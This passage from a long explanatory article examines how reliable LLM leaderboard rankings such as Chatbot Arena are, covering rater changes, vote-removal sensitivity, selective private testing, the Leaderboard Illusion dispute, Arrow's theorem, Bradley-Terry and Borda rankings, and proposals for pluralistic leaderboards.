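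P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart. Dividing by 2.6 gives 0.31, and 38% of the distribution lies above that, so this pair had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% for a gap of 4.3 points.

Jha used the same figures to estimate how likely models would be to swap places on larger leaderboards, assuming they were evenly spaced over the range of about 20 points that the original six covered. With six models, each of the five neighbouring pairs would be 4.0 points apart and have a 6% chance of swapping. Multiplying the five pairs' chances of keeping their order gives about 72%, so the chance of at least one swap is about 28%.

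| Models | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.9997 |

The extrapolation assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed, independent from one model to the next, and just as large for models Jha didn't study. It also assumes that extra models fall within the same range. A swap would be more likely if the models were unevenly spaced and less likely if the range were wider. Some of the 2.6 points must also be due to chance, because even two pools with identical tastes would not give identical verdicts. Comparing two halves of the same pool would show how much.

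Jha checked the six-model estimate by repeatedly resampling MultiPref's pairs and ranking the models again. At least one model moved in 28.2% of the draws, close to the formula's 28.1%, and Jha took this as support for the estimates for ten and twenty models. But the formula's figure assumes evenly spaced models, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. One pair of neighbouring models already had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one model moving can't have been lower than that. For the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%. The resampling also kept the same raters and varied only the pairs they had judged, so it didn't test the effect of changing the raters. The close match therefore looks like a coincidence, which leaves only the formula's assumptions to support the estimates for ten and twenty models.

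The formula still gives a rough idea of which gaps on Arena might survive a change of raters. Between models of similar strength, one point on Arena's scale corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon is therefore a lead of 1.0 percentage point in win rate, and the formula gives a 35% chance that the two models would swap places. The chance falls to 8% for Carbon's 26-point lead over the tenth model, and to less than 1% for its 45-point lead over the thirtieth.

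The differences between age groups in HUMAINE suggest that replacing Arena's volunteers with another population could have a larger effect than Jha's switch from experts to crowdworkers.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The order can also depend on a few particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

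1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has really changed.

Surprising results matter most. If the other models' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's score by about

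(p − y) / S

Here p is the formula's predicted chance of winning, y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes. For a model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents, S is 3,000 × 0.25 = 750. If the model lost a vote it was predicted to win with 90% probability, removing that vote raises its score by 0.9/750, or 0.2 points on Arena's scale. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by about half as much.

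Huang and colleagues applied the method to several sets of human votes that Arena's team had published, and to basketball results for comparison:

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
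| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The smallest sets might be smaller still, because the shortcut can miss votes that matter only in combination.

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved the second-place model to first. Both it and the model it overtook were preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the removed votes, it had lost to Vicuna-13b, a far weaker model, on a question about making Python packages, and to another weak model when a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV.

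Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time. So the votes were unusual, but not necessarily mistakes. For instance, GPT-4's answer about Python packages was much longer, and that visitor may have wanted a brief one.

Removing two votes was enough to change the leader because the two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same score. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to do this, and 63 when they took out the second to fifth models.

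Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because it uses expert raters and carefully chosen questions. Wider gaps between models could also explain it, since MT-Bench compares only six. The basketball result favours the second explanation, because removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team even though nobody disputes who won each game.

### How this differs from sampling error

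Arena's confidence intervals reflect typical random variation, whereas Huang and colleagues tested a worst case by removing the votes that would most affect the ranking. When they instead removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes (about 575) at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and when they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. On every other dataset, removing 1% at random never changed the leader.

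The two-vote result is like an election that a candidate wins by two votes. She still takes office, but the margin is too small to show that the country clearly preferred her. The result doesn't mean that a different model would probably have led if two visitors had stayed at home.

Arena's confidence intervals already show many of these near-ties. But when Huang and colleagues ranked the models by whether their intervals overlapped, removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. Intervals are also usually calculated on the assumption that votes are independent draws from one population. If many voters share a taste, or a few people vote very often, the real uncertainty may be larger than the interval shows. The removal test doesn't need that assumption, because it measures only how the ranking changes when some of Arena's existing votes are removed.

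Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. Using the same Chatbot Arena data, they could change the leader by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. When they required the overtaking model's whole interval to end up above the other's, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Random changes of similar size barely affected the order.

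Anyone who wanted to rig a ranking could use the same calculation to decide which votes to cast. When the votes are honest, it mainly shows how little evidence there is that one of two close models is better.

### The best of ten equal models

Developers can also affect the order by choosing which models to enter, even if every voter is honest and careful.

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and then publishes only the one with the highest score. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error with a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to a printed margin of about ±10. The highest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The winning version will therefore score, on average,

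1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points

too high. That is slightly more than Carbon's lead over Argon. The more versions a company tests, the larger the bonus, although it grows slowly:

| Equal versions tested | Average bonus for the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

New votes reduce the bonus because they weren't used to choose the winner. If the 7.7-point bonus came from 4,000 votes, and the winner then gets 4,000 new ones, its combined score will be about 3.9 points too high. If Arena discarded the old votes, the bonus would disappear.

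*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score creates this kind of bias even if nobody tests privately. The top model is likely to be good, but also lucky. Luck affects a model's score more when it has few votes, so a newcomer that goes straight to first place is more likely to be overrated than an old leader with a narrow margin.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some companies were benefiting from this effect on Arena. They analysed about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles.

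Singh and colleagues collected battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap, so a difference of this size is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would be presenting that noise as a difference in quality.

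The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing. In one passage they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, and in another at about 50 points for twenty. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The table above gives almost the same figure for 50 equal versions.

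The estimates differ partly because real versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. The 38-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so some of it is probably real. Choosing the better version then gives people a model they like more, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark exists to help developers do this. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is an error. Still, a company that tests 27 versions has more chances to find one that suits Arena's visitors than a rival that enters only one, even if the two companies' models are equally good on average.

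LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, counting those that handle images. In its first public answer, LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied on his blog that this does not address the main problem, which is that a developer that sees all the scores first can release whichever model scored highest.

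### Unequal access to data

Battles also give developers a supply of real prompts, and Singh and colleagues found that some developers get many more than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while models with freely downloadable weights had together received 38.6%. LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models and gave a figure of 40.9%, but most of the apparent disagreement is about definitions. LMArena was disputing a figure of just under 9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives the 38.6% total, which is close to LMArena's figure.

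Singh and colleagues tested whether such data could help by training three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data. The win rate against a small Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% for the 30% copy and 65.9% for the 70% copy, compared with 66.5% for the copy trained without it.

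LMArena pointed out that the win rates came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model instead of human voters. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a developer would gain on Arena. It suggests that training on Arena's prompts can improve a model's results on similar prompts without making it more knowledgeable. Similar prompts are likely to come up, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

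Removing models from the site can also alter the order. Singh and colleagues estimated that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's official list of retired models had only 47. They simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B usually beat model D on the first task but usually lost to it on the second. If D left before the second task became common, its score no longer reflected what people were asking for. Its departure also changed the scores of the models that had played against it and the final order of all four models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting one influential model and its votes from real data could also rearrange many of the others.

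### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published a month after the dispute began, said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, the chosen model's score would be labelled "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after its release. That helps, but a model with 4,000 earlier votes would still have two thirds of its boost from luck when the label was removed, assuming the earlier votes still counted. In September 2025, Arena began marking scores as "preliminary" for any released model it had first tested anonymously, regardless of how many versions were tested.

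The company also promised to list retired models publicly and, from July 2025, to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard. Its April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), keeps the public list but says only that Arena will share "portions" of its data. This makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the removal test on the current ranking.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private versions (for example, three at a time) and permanent publication of every score. Arena has adopted neither of these stronger changes. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions, as far as Arena's systems allow, and receive the results privately. A score loses its preliminary label after "enough" new votes, but the document doesn't specify how many. Arena reweights votes to account for unequal numbers of battles,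 but this can't correct for developers choosing among scores that the public never sees.

Readers can still judge whether luck could plausibly explain a particular lead. If the standard error is 5 points, publishing the highest score from about eight equally good versions inflates it by an average of 7 points. An average inflation of 20 points would take more than ten thousand versions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) develops a formal correction for cases where the other versions' scores are secret, which most existing methods can't handle. The correction accounts only for the choice of which model to publish, and no correction of this kind can repair a ranking if someone has manipulated the votes.

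## Can the votes of people who disagree be combined into one right order?

Many honest votes from the right people may still not settle the order. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose Ana cares most about accuracy, Ben about brevity and Cleo about a friendly tone. They rank three models like this:

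| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer model A to model B, Ana and Ben prefer B to model C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever model ranks first, two of the three voters prefer the same other model. There is no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote.

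Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a million people split evenly among these three rankings would produce the same cycle. The Bradley-Terry model would give A, B and C equal scores and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one model in each pair actually gets 67% of the votes. Someone reading the leaderboard might conclude that voters can't tell the models apart.

Suppose most raters prefer model A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No scoring method can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can represent the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no such cycle.

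### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. He considered rules that take a full ranking from every voter and return one full ranking, possibly with ties. The result has to be consistent, so if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

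- The rule works for any rankings the voters might have (unrestricted domain).
- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too (unanimity, or Pareto optimality).
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B, whatever they think of C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the result whatever the others want.

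The proof is short if there are three voters and the rule must treat all voters alike and all models alike, a stricter requirement than having no dictator. Independence then requires every two-to-one split to have the same outcome. If the majority's choice always goes higher, the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo produce a circle, and if the minority's choice always does, they produce the same circle in reverse. So every two-to-one split must be a tie.

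Now suppose Ben changes his ranking to match Ana's, which is A, B, C, while Cleo still ranks them C, A, B. The voters split two to one on A versus C and on B versus C, so both pairs tie. Since A and B both tie with C, they should tie with each other. But all three voters prefer A to B, so unanimity requires A to be higher. Arrow's full proof shows that giving some voters more influence doesn't remove this conflict unless one voter has all of it.

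The theorem matters for leaderboards because they are full rankings. A simple majority vote between two models meets every condition, but problems can arise when the results for many pairs must be combined into one ranking. Arena's voters compare only two models at a time, which doesn't avoid these problems because it gives the software less information than full rankings would. Similar impossibility results exist for the separate task of choosing a single winner.

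One of several known ways to avoid cycles is to assume that preferences follow a pattern. Suppose models differ only in the length of their answers, and each voter likes a model less the further its answers are from her ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority votes can't form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every rival. But the raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed about length, format, technical detail and refusals, and Black's result doesn't extend to preferences that vary in several ways at once.

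Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than he allowed. The voting rules he considered use only the order in which each voter ranks the options. If we could also measure how much each voter gains from each model, and compare these gains between people, we could add them up and rank the models by the total.

The remaining option is to give up one of the conditions. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but may not produce a consistent order. The Bradley-Terry model always produces one, but it doesn't satisfy independence.

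### What Bradley-Terry does when people differ

Suppose three of five voters rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. These rankings produce no cycle. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it is also most voters' first choice. B beats C by five votes to none.

If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. On Arena's scale, B scores 53 points above A, and A scores 216 points above C.

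| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fit predicts that B will usually beat A, when in fact A usually beats B.

B comes first because the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For A, the predicted rates of 0.42 and 0.78 add up to 1.20, as do the actual rates of 0.60 and 0.60. A model's predicted total rises with its score, so the model with the higher actual total must have the higher score. This step is exact only if every model faces the same opponents, so the proof includes an imaginary tie between each model and itself. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so the scores rank B first, A second and C third.

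The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. Each of the five voters compares each option with two rivals, so dividing an option's points by ten gives its average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

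Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley-Terry order is the order of average win rates if votes are plentiful and every pair is equally likely to come up. This holds even when there is hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data, such as who the voter is, what standard she applies or what mistakes she makes. It also holds if nobody chooses in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes.

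They also studied hidden context in an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on the votes and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases. The figure was 4% with only harmlessness votes and 25% with both, a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked to make.

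B's first place in the five-voter example is debatable. Three people rank A first but the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with strong but narrower support. A common criticism is that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Someone choosing one chatbot for a whole school might reasonably prefer B, while someone who thinks the majority should decide would choose A.

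The influence of C is harder to defend. Removing C from the leaderboard leaves only the direct votes between A and B, and A then leads by 60% to 40%, even though no voter has changed her mind about either model. This is the failure of independence that Arrow's theorem makes likely in any rule that always gives an order.

The order also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compared A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. Arena's weighting for uneven pairing should largely prevent this, though it can't do much when a pair has very few comparisons.

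Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, fitting Bradley-Terry to those choices gives yet another rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals each one beats. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The same five people's votes therefore produce different winners depending on whether a developer combines them before or during the fitting.

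The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the three people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A comes first with 0.6. Arena's blind voting makes such pretence difficult for an ordinary voter, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who know how developers will use their choices have a reason to exaggerate.

### Ignoring a unanimous vote

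Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested methods like Bradley-Terry against two conditions, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires a method to return the order that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

Bradley-Terry fails majority consistency even on a simple leaderboard. In the five-voter example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, but the fit puts B first. Bradley-Terry does satisfy unanimity on a simple leaderboard. If every voter ranks one model above another, anyone who prefers the lower model to some third model also prefers the higher model to that third one, so the higher model has the better average win rate.

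Reward models can fail both conditions. They have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods can rank one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second.

Their proof uses three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a nearly identical copy of each. Most comparisons are between answers that differ a lot, and those comparisons largely determine the weights. The majority likes *a* best, and *a* scores high on one feature, so that feature gets a positive weight. The copy of *c* has slightly less of that feature than *c*, so the fit ranks the copy lower, even though every voter prefers it to *c*.

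Perfect agreement among raters is rare, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Real reward models also usually learn their features, although Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later found the same failure in richer models. Ge and colleagues designed an alternative based on the Copeland rule that meets both conditions, so Arrow's theorem does not make the failure unavoidable.

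### Adding near-copies of a model

If the order of two models can depend on a third, it can also depend on how many versions of a model are on the leaderboard. Suppose the developer of A in the five-voter example adds several near-copies of A. Voters choose between these versions at random and rank each copy against B and C exactly as they rank A.

| Extra copies of A | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | First place |
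|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 | B |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.600 | B |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.540 | 0.520 | A |

Each copy adds another opponent that usually beats B. With three copies, A ranks first, even though neither A nor the raters' opinions have changed.

Arena's boards include many closely related models, such as the versions of Gemini 4 and Claude in its top ten. If the Bradley-Terry formula described every pair exactly, a model's score wouldn't depend on its opponents, so including closely related models would make no difference. Their effect therefore depends on how badly the formula fits, and nobody seems to have measured it for Arena's current ranking.

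Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard way of fitting reward models is sensitive to near-copies of answers, and demonstrated this with a small simulation. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After they added near-copies of some answers, descriptions about art scored highest. They chose the setup to show the problem, so the simulation doesn't measure how often near-copies change results in practice.

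Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so that a group of copies counts roughly as one. In their simulation, this kept average scores almost unchanged when copies were added. Someone still has to decide what counts as close, and when whole models are compared, two versions might write nearly identical emails but very different code.

Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialized in the skill that came up most in the prompts and neglected the others. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) argues that ratings should stay the same when someone adds copies, a property it calls clone invariance, partly because this would stop people from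 skewing a leaderboard by adding many similar entries.

### A mild preference counts as much as a strong one

A vote for A over B doesn't show whether the voter slightly prefers A or can't stand B. Suppose the five voters had given marks out of ten, and each always votes for the model she would mark higher. Here are two sets of marks that would produce exactly the same votes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
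| First set: three voters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| First set: two voters | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second set: three voters | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Second set: two voters | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

A is far better on average with one set of marks, and B is far better with the other. No rule can be used to work out from the votes which set is correct. In the top half of the table, the average marks and the majority both give the order A, B, C, but Bradley-Terry puts B first.

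Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. A minority need to know about the grant to work out how they can afford university. If developers train the chatbot on everyone's votes, it will learn to mention the grant less, which will badly hurt the students who need it. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

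Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average benefit when people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same ordinary pattern for every option. The grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions vary much more about answers that mention the grant than about the others.

Asking for scores instead of votes would help only if the scores meant the same thing to everyone, and one person's 9 may be another's 6. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and many economists came to avoid such comparisons. Harsanyi disagreed. He thought people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that people are similar enough for this to be reasonable.

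It is hard to avoid such comparisons entirely. Anyone who thinks the chatbot should mention the grant is judging that mentioning it matters more to the poorer students than leaving it out matters to the richer ones. That judgement seems safe because money for university is at stake. When one person likes bullet points and another hates them, there is much less evidence for judging whose preference matters more.

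Researchers can get some evidence of how strongly people feel without asking them for scores. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to choose can carry this information. They also describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of voters there are and how common each type is. Single comparisons can't reveal this. For example, a population in which nobody cares and one that is bitterly divided in half both produce a 50% win rate.

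### How much could be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the results could be if strength of preference matters. They assume that each option has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that utilities are comparable between people. A rule's distortion is the best option's average utility divided by the average utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses the best option, while a distortion of 3 means it might choose one only a third as good.

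In their model, each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own utilities, and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options, even with unlimited voters. For the Borda count, and therefore for Bradley-Terry, the distortion is always higher than this limit but never higher than its square.

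| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit for any rule | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the distortion of Bradley-Terry is at least about β, roughly twice the limit. A rule that chooses by a suitable lottery achieves the limit exactly.

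The guarantees get worse as voters become more reliable, because win rates then contain less information about how strongly voters prefer one option to another. An unreliable voter picks her preferred option more often when her preference is strong, but a very reliable voter nearly always picks it, even when her preference is weak.

For example, let β be 5, and suppose a fifth of people value model A at 1 and every other model at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and all the other models at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins about 50% of its comparisons. The other models also win 50% of their comparisons against each other. Win rates therefore put A level with the other models, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

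Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Chatbot Arena, where utility means how useful a model is to a random user with a random task. In the worst case, the top model could be about β times less useful than another model on the list. They add that the gap could be unlimited for some uneven ways of choosing which pairs of models to compare, and that Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. In that passage, they don't discuss Arena's weighting, which is meant to correct for the uneven selection.

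These are worst cases over invented populations, and they don't show that Arena's leader is a bad choice. Few real users would value a leading model at 0. The calculation also depends on comparing utilities between people, so someone who agrees with Robbins would say that distortion has no meaning. If such comparisons are valid, the calculation shows that even perfect data from pairwise votes can't guarantee that the most useful model ranks first.

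### How common are cycles, and is Bradley-Terry good enough?

If three people rank three models at random, they produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time. Adding models creates more sets of three that could form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions about random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of options grows. But real voters agree about a lot, for example that a leading model usually beats a small, old one. A single cycle among 427 models would also matter little if it involved three models in the middle of the table.

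*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in real data, but its "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, speed and length of output. In 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test, at least one set of three measurements produced a cycle among three models. The high count is not surprising, because the researchers searched every combination and needed only one example per subject. Still, the result suggests how the votes of people who each care about a different quality could form a cycle.

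There seems to be no published count of cycles in Arena's votes, so the best evidence is indirect. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) analysed about 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model with a statistical test, because a mismatch as large as the one they found would have only a one in a thousand chance of occurring if the model were correct.

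They then compared how well different rating systems predicted the next vote, measured by log loss. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. Elo, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, scored 0.6607. A system that gives each model several numbers and can represent cycles scored 0.6611, and using each pair's past win rate scored 0.6619. On the card game Hearthstone, both more flexible systems did better than Elo, so the comparison can detect patterns that a single score misses.

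If strong cycles were common on Arena, the flexible systems should have had an advantage there too. But the votes can't rule out weak cycles. Each pair of models has about 180 votes on average, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a cycle in which each model beats the next 52% of the time. The leading models are usually this close, so there could be an undetected cycle among them. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 votes on every pair.

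The shortage of votes is also the best argument for Bradley-Terry. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so nine million votes are only about 100 per pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula needs only one number fewer than there are models, which is 426 here. Bradley-Terry is also the least committal choice in that, of all the sets of win rates that give each model the same average, it produces the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the results are. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed, on data built to contain cycles, that a more flexible model can describe them. Such a model, however, needs enough votes to tell a real cycle from chance.

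A Bradley-Terry ranking has a clear meaning even when people disagree. With even weighting and enough votes, it orders models by how often their answers would beat those of another model picked at random from the list. For a given set of models, voters and prompts, there is one correct ranking of this kind. But it may not put the majority's favourite first, or the model that does people the most good. When one model is far ahead of another with nearly every kind of voter, it will usually rank higher by all three measures. Near the top of Arena, where a few points separate the models, the choice of measure could change which one comes first.

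## What could be published instead of a single order?

If the choice of measure can decide which model comes first, a leaderboard's publisher could choose a measure designed for people who disagree, or publish more than one result. Some proposals use the votes Arena already has, while others require asking people different questions.

### Giving a large minority a place near the top

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, start with two invented populations that rank six models, A to F. In the divided population, 60% of people rank the models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The varied population has ten different rankings, each held by a tenth of the people. Half of them rank A first, 30% rank B first and 20% rank C first, and everyone ranks F fourth.

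Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same order, A to F. Suppose people try the top three models to find one they like. Everyone in the varied population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population find only the three models they like least.

| Share of people who prefer | Divided population | Varied population |
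|---|---|---|
| F to A | 40% | 40% |
| F to B | 40% | 40% |
| F to C | 40% | 40% |
| F to all three | 40% | 0% |

If each vote comes from a different person, the votes can show that F gets 40% against each rival, but not whether the same people prefer F every time. Finding that out requires several votes from each person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. The top k models in a ranking are locally stable if, for each model outside them, at most 1/k of people prefer it to all k. In the divided population, 40% of people prefer F to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the top three are not locally stable. Replacing C with F makes them stable, because the top three then include everyone's favourite. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k, from one to the full list.

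To fill k places, their algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Ask a random sample of people to compare several pairs each. From the answers, calculate a random mix of small committees (sets of models) that leaves few people, on average, preferring any one outsider.
2. Pick the committee in that mix that satisfies the most people. A person counts as satisfied if she likes her favourite in it at least as much as her favourite in about a quarter of the committees drawn from the mix.
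3. Give the chosen models their places and set the satisfied people aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else, filling about half of the remaining places each time.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its people unsatisfied. After two rounds, a quarter of the places are still open but at most about a sixteenth of the people are still unsatisfied, so the places don't run out too soon. To get a ranking, the researchers build committees of one, two, four, eight and so on, and list their members in that order.

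The proven guarantee is weak. It limits the share of people who prefer the same outsider to about 16/k for a committee and 64/k for a ranking. For a top ten, these limits are 160% and 640%, so they rule out nothing. The case for the method therefore depends on its performance in simulations.

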